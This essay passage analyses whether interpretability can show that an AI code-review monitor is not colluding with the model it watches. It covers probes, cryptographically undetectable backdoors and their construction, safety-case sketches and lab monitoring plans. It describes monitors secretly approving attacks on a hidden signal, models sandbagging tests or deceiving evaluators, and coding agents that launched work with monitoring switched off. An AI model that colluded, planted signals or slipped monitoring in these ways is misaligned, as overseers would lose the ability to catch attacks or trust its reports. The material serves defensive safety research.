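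They also tested probes on a fault that no interpretability researcher had installed. Several Chinese models give false answers to some politically sensitive questions and truthful answers at other times. All four kinds of probe distinguished the false answers from the truthful ones with an AUROC of at least 98% on every model except the smallest. This is some evidence that probes can work on models other than the laboratory's own model organisms, though another model judged which answers were false, and nobody verified what the Chinese models believed.

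According to work that Mohsin and Rahman cite, some trained models evade such probes. None of the model organisms in these three studies is a monitor that reacts to a signal, so their detection rates are at best a rough guide to how well the company's search would work.

### Backdoors that no efficient search can find

For certain networks, cryptography sets a limit on what any search can achieve. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, consider a malicious trainer who delivers a classifier and keeps a secret key. With the key, the trainer can alter any input slightly so that the classifier's answer flips. The backdoor is undetectable if no efficient algorithm without the key can tell this classifier from an honestly trained one. ("Efficient" here means that the running time grows no faster than some power of the problem's size.)

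The first construction works for any classifier and uses digital signatures. Signing a message requires a secret key, while anyone can use the public key to check a signature but not to produce one. The trainer adds a check that treats one part of the input as a message and another part as its signature, and changes the classifier's answer if the signature is valid. In a monitor that reads code, the message could be the code and the signature could be encoded in its spacing.

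This construction assumes only that one-way functions exist (functions that are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse). Even someone with the complete network can't efficiently find an input on which it differs from the original, so the company could test candidate signals indefinitely without finding one that changes the score. But the construction doesn't hide the checking mechanism. A researcher who looked inside the network might notice it and still be unable to produce a signal that triggers it.

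The second construction is undetectable even to someone who has all the weights and the training data, which is the "white-box" case. It applies to networks with one hidden layer of random features:

*h*(*x*) = sign( Σ *w_i* cos(2π(*g_i* · *x* + *b_i*)) )

The *g_i* are random weights, the *b_i* are random shifts, and training sets only the *w_i*. The malicious trainer draws the *g_i* from a distribution that depends on a secret vector. Adding this vector to an input shifts each *g_i* · *x* by roughly a whole number plus a half, which flips the sign of every cosine and therefore of the answer.

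Any efficient method for distinguishing these weights from ordinary random ones would also efficiently solve certain lattice problems. Cryptographers believe that is infeasible, and they base newer encryption schemes on these problems. Goldwasser and colleagues give a similar construction for one-hidden-layer networks with ReLUs (units that replace negative numbers with zero), which assumes instead that it is hard to find a sparse pattern hidden in random data. If the assumptions hold, every efficient search of these networks has *d* practically equal to *f*, so a clean result leaves the probability of a backdoor essentially unchanged.

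The theorem therefore rules out a general method for certifying any neural network as free of backdoors. It doesn't show that trained language models contain undetectable ones. Someone has to plant the backdoor deliberately, and the proof gives no reason to expect anything similar from ordinary training. A language model also has many layers, and training adjusts nearly all its weights. Goldwasser and colleagues leave open whether their white-box backdoors would survive even a little further training. *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features* (2026) implements part of the cosine construction for the same simple kind of network, but omits the step that links it to the hard lattice problem.

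The theorem assumes that the searcher doesn't have the key. If the policy model and the monitor are copies, and the policy model makes its signals without outside help, then the monitor's weights contain whatever is needed to make them, so the theorem's guarantee wouldn't apply. It might apply if a hostile developer gave the key to the policy model separately.

A company that can't find a signal may still be able to remove it. Goldwasser and colleagues show that averaging a classifier's answers over slightly altered inputs neutralises a backdoor, provided the alterations are larger than the ones the backdoor relies on. The company's program that renames variables and reorders functions works similarly. If it also reformatted the code, it would remove a signature hidden in the spacing, even if nobody knew the signature was there.

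### Can interpretability exclude deception?

Many people turn to interpretability because a deceptive model can say whatever its developers want to hear, while faking its internal computation seems much harder. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, argues in an essay on the urgency of interpretability that looking inside models might let developers block all jailbreaks systematically, where today they have to discover each one by trial. (A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to ignore its safety training.)

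In *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI*, Nanda (2025), who leads an interpretability team at Google DeepMind, says he no longer believes that interpretability is the only realistic route to highly reliable safeguards. He objects that people hold behavioural tests to a strict standard and interpretability to a lenient one, even though interpretability has fundamental problems of its own. Networks store more concepts than they have dimensions, so the concepts overlap, and the best tools for separating them make errors. The problem gets worse when someone has to prove a negative. Nanda asks how a researcher would know that they hadn't missed the deception, and whether they would need to understand 90%, 99% or 99.99% of the model.

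One reader replied that understanding 99.9% of a model would be enough, because the developer could run only that part. The company would then have to rebuild the monitor from features that researchers had checked. Another reader objected that explanations so far account for at most about 20 to 50% of even the tiny parts of a model they cover. A further reply pointed out that the exact values of the features could carry unnoticed information even if every feature had a sensible name.

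Nanda's claim is narrower than the post's title suggests. He uses "high reliability" to mean something like a 99.9% chance of stopping a catastrophe, and his claim is about systems much more intelligent than people. He expects earlier systems to be far easier to evaluate, and thinks imperfect methods could make them much safer. He also isn't very confident about how far interpretability will progress, especially if AI systems do the research. His view is consistent with using a search to lower the probability from 10% to 2.3%, but not with treating that search as proof.

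He proposes a portfolio of imperfect tests, in which interpretability adds a signal whose errors are not strongly correlated with those of the other tests. He repeats the idea in an interview with 80,000 Hours, where he also calls probes a simple and boring technique that works. The value of such a portfolio depends on how correlated the errors are. Suppose, again with invented figures, that an interpretability search has a detection rate of 45% and a behavioural test has one of 60%, both with *f* = 5%. If the probability of collusion starts at 10%, a clean result lowers it to 6.0% for the search alone and 4.5% for the behavioural test alone.

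If the errors of the search and the behavioural test are independent, a colluding monitor passes both with probability 0.55 × 0.40 = 22%, and an honest one with probability 0.95 × 0.95, or about 90%, which gives a posterior probability of collusion of 2.6%. But if the search catches only colluding monitors that the behavioural test also catches, and both raise the same false alarms, the posterior stays at 4.5%. In the best case, the search would catch every colluding monitor that the behavioural test missed, so none would pass both.

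Using activations for one test and scores for the other doesn't guarantee that their errors are independent. If neither the search nor the behavioural test includes a change that contains `heron_count`, both will miss the collusion for the same reason. In the 2025 conference talk *White-box Methods for AI Control*, Nanda warns against trusting a method because looking inside a model feels safer, and says that any such advantage should show up in experiments. The company could check for independence by running both tests on the same 20 colluding organisms. With these detection rates, the search should miss about 11 and the behavioural test about 8. If their errors are independent, both should miss the same four or five. If the search misses all eight that the behavioural test misses, it adds little as a second opinion.

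Examining the training data would be a test with quite different blind spots. Lamerton and Roger had a language model rate samples of their training conversations, and it picked out ones that taught the secret loyalty even when these were a small fraction of the data, though less precisely as the fraction fell. With this method, nobody has to guess the trigger while questioning the finished model. It would do little to detect collusion that arose by accident, because none of the individual training examples might look suspicious.

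### Different kinds of clean result

A search that finds nothing is easier to interpret if the same procedure has worked on a monitor with a known fault. If erasing a feature doesn't change the scores of the company's monitor, the edit may have been too weak. The researcher should first show that an edit of the same kind and strength raises the scores of a monitor trained to collude.

Every test also misses effects that are too small. In the earlier example, random edits moved the score by up to 0.05, so a drop of 0.04 would have gone unnoticed. A drop of that size would leave an attack that scores 0.90 well above the company's threshold of 0.70, but it would take one that scores 0.72 down to 0.68, below the threshold.

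| Result | What it supports | What it doesn't support | What would strengthen it |
|---|---|---|---|
| No probe alarm | The monitor probably did not collude on these inputs in the way the probe was trained to detect, to the extent that *d* exceeds *f* | The monitor would ignore other kinds of signal, or would behave the same under conditions that the inputs didn't include | Blind tests on organisms with kinds of signal left out of the probe's training data |
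| No suspicious feature | No feature in the dictionary was unusually common in the low-scoring changes examined | The dictionary has a feature for every signal, or no group of ordinary-looking features produces collusion together | A dictionary trained on the company's own code, which recovers the signal in a colluding organism |
| No effect of edits | None of the tested features is needed, by itself, to keep these scores low, within the range of the random edits | No backup mechanism exists, no untested feature matters, or the same features would have no effect on an attack that carries a signal | Edits to pairs of features, features added as well as erased, and a colluding organism on which the same edits work |

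## What place could such a result take in a safety case?

A clean search lowers the probability that a monitor colludes without bringing it to zero. The result can still be useful in a safety case, which has to show only that the system is acceptably safe, according to Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*. The developer has to say how much risk is acceptable and what evidence limits each part of that risk.

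Probably the fullest early plan for using interpretability this way is the first of three safety case sketches that Anthropic published in 2024.

### Anthropic's interpretability sketch

Anthropic imagined a developer whose model might be able to cause a catastrophe and to deceive the people who evaluate it. The developer has to rule out three kinds of sabotage:

- harmful actions inside an organisation, such as adding subtle software vulnerabilities over many separate tasks;
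- hiding behaviour until deployment, for instance by doing badly on purpose in a test of dangerous skills;
- undermining oversight, for instance by letting an unsafe model through when it serves as a monitor.

The imagined developer learns a dictionary of features for every layer of the model, then lists concepts related to sabotage, such as deception and secret agendas. To find matching features, the developer has a weaker model label the whole dictionary, and checks which features become active when researchers instruct or steer the model to misbehave. People then review the candidates by hand. Features of moderate concern, such as deception, may often be active in harmless conversations, so the developer watches only for frequent activity. Features of high concern, such as intent to carry out a harmful plan, should be active so rarely that the developer can end any session in which one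 becomes active.

The developer tests these choices on three model organisms. Some of the features must be active every time an organism misbehaves and inactive in harmless situations, and switching them off must prevent the misbehaviour. Three organisms are very few, so even if the test succeeds on all three, the formula for the upper bound on the miss rate allows a rate as high as 63 per cent.

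The sketch therefore depends heavily on a further test, in which a red team builds misaligned models that try to misbehave without being caught, and a blue team runs the whole procedure on them. The red team knows the procedure but not the particular features, and must explain how each fault could plausibly arise in training.

To check that the dictionary isn't missing important features, the developer measures how many training examples it takes to plant a backdoor and how many the dictionary needs to learn a feature. If a backdoor takes 500 examples and a feature takes 100, the developer has to run dictionary learning on at least a fifth of the training data. If a feature takes 2,000, even the 500 in the full training data are too few. Anthropic expects accidental faults to need more examples than a deliberate backdoor, but concedes that the experiment might not give a practical answer.

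The developer must also never use the features in training. If it rewarded the model for keeping a deception feature inactive, the model might learn to deceive without activating the feature, and the developer could no longer rely on the feature to detect deception.

This rule matters once the imaginary company has found the feature that responds to `heron_count` and wants to retrain the monitor. If it trains the monitor until that feature stops responding, an inactive feature is no longer evidence of honesty. It would do better to retrain on honest reviews, then check the monitor with features and test signals that weren't used in the retraining. Anthropic notes that a complete ban on training against features might have significant drawbacks, and that a weaker rule might be enough.

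All the experiments in the sketch are hypothetical, and Anthropic assumed they would go well. It published the sketches to get feedback and thought none of them fully succeeded. For this one, it worried that real misalignment might arise differently from the faults in the organisms, and that features might stop working as detectors over a long conversation. It also didn't know what to conclude if the red team won a round and the blue team then improved its procedure and won all the others.

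### The same argument for a monitor

For a monitor, the company should choose features by their effect on the monitor's score rather than by their subject. Anthropic points out that a feature for harmful intent may be active when a model merely writes about Voldemort, the villain of the Harry Potter books. Because a monitor's job is to look for harmful plans, an honest monitor might activate this feature every time it catches an attack. When there is an alarm, the company can send the change to a reviewer instead of ending the session.

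The top claim of the company's safety case could be that this monitor approves at most 7 per cent of attacks when the company uses it only to flag or approve changes to its website's code. Honest misses account for 5 of those percentage points, which leaves 2 for collusion of any kind. The claim depends on four subclaims.

| Subclaim | Evidence | How far current methods can support it |
|---|---|---|
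| Output limits: the monitor can only return a score, and the company uses the score only to flag or approve | The program around the monitor, its access permissions, and logs of where the scores go | Almost fully, with ordinary software security |
| Skill: the monitor catches 95 per cent of attacks when it has no cue to collude | Test attacks made by several methods, including the least favourable one | Partly, because real attacks may differ from the tests |
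| Signals: no signal makes the monitor approve noticeably more attacks | The same attacks with and without signals, and a search that has worked on colluding organisms | Partly, and only for the kinds of signal in the tests and organisms |
| Signal-free collusion: the score matches the monitor's own judgement, whoever gains from the attack and whether or not it looks like a test | A probe for the internal judgement, attacks that vary who gains, suppression of test awareness, and a retrained copy | Least of all, because honest monitors can also show a gap between judgement and score |

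The company should start with the output limits, which are the easiest to check. If the monitor can run commands on the live website, a low rate of approved attacks is little evidence of how much harm the monitor could do.

For signal-free collusion, Anthropic's third sketch suggests evidence that doesn't come from interpretability. The sketch is specifically for a model that other safety measures rely on, such as a monitor. The imagined developer chooses a model with fairly simple fine-tuning, because a monitor probably doesn't need training on long tasks. The developer gives the model a private scratchpad and adjusts the model until it deceives in between 10 and 90 per cent of cases. It then repeats the fine-tuning without showing the scratchpad to the system that assigns the rewards. If deceptive answers receive lower rewards than honest ones and become rarer, the fine-tuning probably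 doesn't encourage deception. The developer still needs separate evidence that the model wasn't deceptive before fine-tuning.

Anthropic adds that a little deception may be acceptable, since a model that grades tests and deceives in 1 per cent of cases can change the result by at most 1 per cent. This argument doesn't apply to a monitor that looks for rare attacks. The colluding monitor in the earlier example acts on a signal in only six of every 100,000 changes, but it approves 62 per cent of the attacks.

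The search result changes the probability of collusion used in the calculation. Suppose, as before, that the search lowers this probability from 10 to 2.3 per cent, and that a colluding monitor would approve 62 per cent of attacks, compared with 5 per cent for a monitor that isn't colluding. The expected share of approved attacks is then 0.977 × 5% + 0.023 × 62%, or 6.3 per cent, which is below the limit of 7 per cent. Without the search it would be 10.7 per cent.

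A plan that succeeds only if the monitor approves three attacks is a harder case. An honest monitor would approve all three about once in 8,000 tries. The clean search lowers the estimated chance from one in 42 to about one in 180, and nearly all of that comes from the remaining 2.3 per cent chance of collusion. The same search could therefore satisfy a company that worries about single attacks but be far too weak for one that worries about longer plans. The second company would need a much better search, or another safeguard that doesn't depend on this monitor.

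### What developers and evaluators ask for

In September 2026 OpenAI published guidelines called *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*. *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, in The Indian Express, reports that they cover only reinforcement learning, not the later use of a model, and rely on alignment training, containment and monitoring. Monitoring should run live, catch as many misaligned actions as possible, alert a person on call and automatically pause a dangerous training run. OpenAI describes safety cases as an "aspirational north star" and doubts that they can yet be as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power.

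In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, the blogger thezvi lists further items from the guidelines, including worst-case stress tests, written dissents and approval by senior leaders. thezvi thinks the full list would be far better than current practice but wouldn't amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced system, and distrusts its reliance on enumerating risks. A monitor's safety case has the same problem if it consists of a list of signals that the monitor ignores. Neither account of the guidelines mentions examining the monitor's activations.

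OpenAI plans to require each kind of workload to have its own safety case for monitoring, and to automatically shut down any workload that doesn't meet the standard, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s coding agents talked themselves out of being monitored* (2026). The plan follows several cases in which agents launched new work with the monitoring switched off, so its first purpose is presumably to make sure that a monitor is running. OpenAI also intends to investigate why this happened by probing the activations of the agents, not the monitors.

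OpenAI's evidence about alignment is mostly behavioural. Its *How we measure alignment* describes fixed tests, observation of models during training and real work, and AI auditors that vary a task repeatedly to provoke misbehaviour. OpenAI wants to make such auditing a core source of evidence for its safety cases. Such an auditor could also help examine a monitor, for instance by rewriting an attack hundreds of times and looking for a version with an unexpectedly low score, but it could find a collusion signal this way only if one of the rewrites happened to contain it.

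OpenAI tests its monitors on recorded incidents, simulated attacks and synthetic transcripts. It reports, without giving detection rates, that monitors based on its model GPT-5.6 Sol caught significantly more than those based on two sister models, Terra and Luna, partly because it had tuned the monitoring prompt for Sol. Tests like these mainly support the skill subclaim.

Apollo Research, which evaluates AI models, comes closer to the question of collusion. In November 2026 it set out six claims about monitoring, the third of which is that the monitors are trusted. A search inside the monitor could be part of the evidence for that claim. For training and selecting monitors, Apollo Research wants an almost unlimited supply of reliably labelled transcripts, including some from tasks where researchers know for certain whether the fault is present. These transcripts are again behavioural evidence.

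In its governance work, Apollo Research names a model's written reasoning as a primary way to detect test awareness with the access developers now voluntarily give evaluators. A monitor that returns only a score produces no written reasoning, so evaluators would have a stronger case for asking to see its activations.

The UK's AI Security Institute has studied how easy the watched models are to catch. In May 2026 it described how oversight was likely to erode without effective intervention. Taylor and colleagues then tracked the relevant properties in frontier models before their release, and reported in December that many of these properties were weakening, some faster than expected. OpenAI also treats monitorability mainly as a property of the watched model. For example, it says a model that writes down its intention to cheat is easier to monitor than one that doesn't.

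These findings weaken the skill subclaim even if every monitor is honest. If the company's next policy model writes less revealing reasoning, the monitor may catch 85 per cent of attacks instead of 95, and even a perfect search of its activations would not restore the lost detections. The company would notice the drop only through performance measurements like those METR works on.

In these proposals, only Apollo's third claim directly concerns whether the monitor can be trusted. None of the OpenAI plans described here requires evidence from the monitor's internals.

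### Which of OpenAI's monitors have a narrow output?

OpenAI monitors its most capable models in four layers, which spend little computation on most activity and more on whatever looks suspicious.

The first layer consists of probes on the policy model's activations. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) describes an earlier version of the system in which the probes ran on every token the model produced. OpenAI sets them to catch as many cases as possible and accepts the resulting false alarms. There is little need to check a probe for collusion, because its output is very narrow and its small set of fixed weights has no aims of its own. It may still miss an attack that leaves the policy model's activations looking ordinary.

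OpenAI is still assessing whether the probes detect unfamiliar kinds of misbehaviour, so it also sends a random 5 per cent of unflagged activity to the second layer. A single attack that the probes miss has a one in 20 chance of reaching that layer. If a plan takes three such attacks, there is a 14 per cent chance that at least one reaches it. Some activity, including OpenAI's internal coding work, goes straight to the second layer, according to NDTV Profit.

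The second layer is a reviewer model, which reads the agent's recent conversation, reasoning and tool use with the same context the agent had. If it flags something, an investigating agent takes over. This reviewer fits the narrow-output argument best. A false alarm at this stage uses computation rather than a person's time. OpenAI also says that it doesn't change a training sample's reward or remove the sample from training when the monitors flag it. The reviewer therefore can't use its flags to shape what the policy model learns.

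The reviewer is also a capable language model, possibly closely related to the agent it watches, and a long transcript leaves plenty of room for signals. OpenAI would have to search the reviewer the same way it searches its monitor. It would also have to ensure that the reviewer passes on only a flag, because a written explanation could mislead the investigator.

The third layer, the investigator, can read the agent's full history and run code. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* adds that it can decide whether a case needs human intervention. The investigator's role is far too wide for the argument to apply, because it has tools, a long record to draw on and a reconstruction of events to write. For sensitive workloads, a fourth layer compares the transcript with network logs and other records before deciding whether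 to alert a person. Its final decision may be a yes or no, but OpenAI would have to establish what else it can write or change before reaching that decision.

The wide roles of the later layers also weaken the case for the reviewer. The narrow-output argument assumes that flagging an attack prevents harm. In a layered system, a colluding investigator can dismiss the flag, so even an honest reviewer would not prevent the harm. Even without collusion, if the reviewer, the investigator and the fourth layer each passed on 95 per cent of attacks independently, only 86 per cent would reach a person. If all three are versions of one model, the same collusion could affect all of them.

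OpenAI could limit this risk by sending a random share of the reviewer's flags directly to people, much as it sends a random share of unflagged activity past the probes. People would then see some of the cases the investigator dismissed.

### When the evidence expires

Each new version of the monitor needs a new search, because the features and probes were derived from the old weights. Anthropic's sketch includes two ways to reduce this work. The developer can learn the features once and reuse them if experiments show that they keep their meaning through later training. Otherwise, it can validate the procedure for finding features and rerun it on each version.

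Further training counts as a new version even when it seems minor, as Laubrock's experiment with news texts suggests. A new prompt or threshold doesn't change how the activations basically work, but it can change the scores, so the company would at least have to repeat the skill tests and the paired comparisons. OpenAI's experience with Sol shows how much a monitor's performance can depend on a prompt written for it.

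A new policy model can invalidate the evidence even if the monitor stays the same, because the new model may write different text, with attacks that are harder to spot or signals that never occurred in the old records. Help Net Security's *What happens to oversight when AI agents write a lab’s own code* (2026), which reports an analysis by researchers at the University of Oxford and SaferAI, notes that a monitor keeps judging a new model by the old one's standards until somebody updates its rules. The output limits are likely to still hold after a change of policy model, but the company would have to test skill again and search the monitor on the new model's output. OpenAI likewise warns that evidence that established confidence in one generation of models may not be enough for the next.

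The monitor's role can widen even if its output stays the same. OpenAI is working on a safeguard that would pause an agent's activity if nobody dismisses a critical alert within 30 minutes. For models with the most dangerous cyber skills, a version of its system for outside customers can already pause a conversation. Once a flag stops work automatically, a false alarm can do harm, so the safety case must also cover signals that raise scores. The same applies if a team starts training on old scores, perhaps without knowing that the safety case forbids it.

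In the safety case, the company could record the versions of both models, the prompt, the threshold and the permitted use. If any of these differed from the record, its program could hold every change for a human reviewer. This would resemble OpenAI's plan to terminate workloads without an adequate monitoring safety case.

The analysis that Help Net Security reports describes how safeguards weaken through decisions that each seem sensible. Exceptions to permissions accumulate, and people trim monitoring rules that have never flagged anything real. A probe for `heron_count` might run for years without an alarm, which would make it an obvious candidate for removal. The analysis also found that developers' public documents name a role that can approve temporary use of a model before an audit is complete, but none that can withdraw the approval. The company's safety case should name the person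 who can take the monitor out of use when the evidence supporting it has expired.
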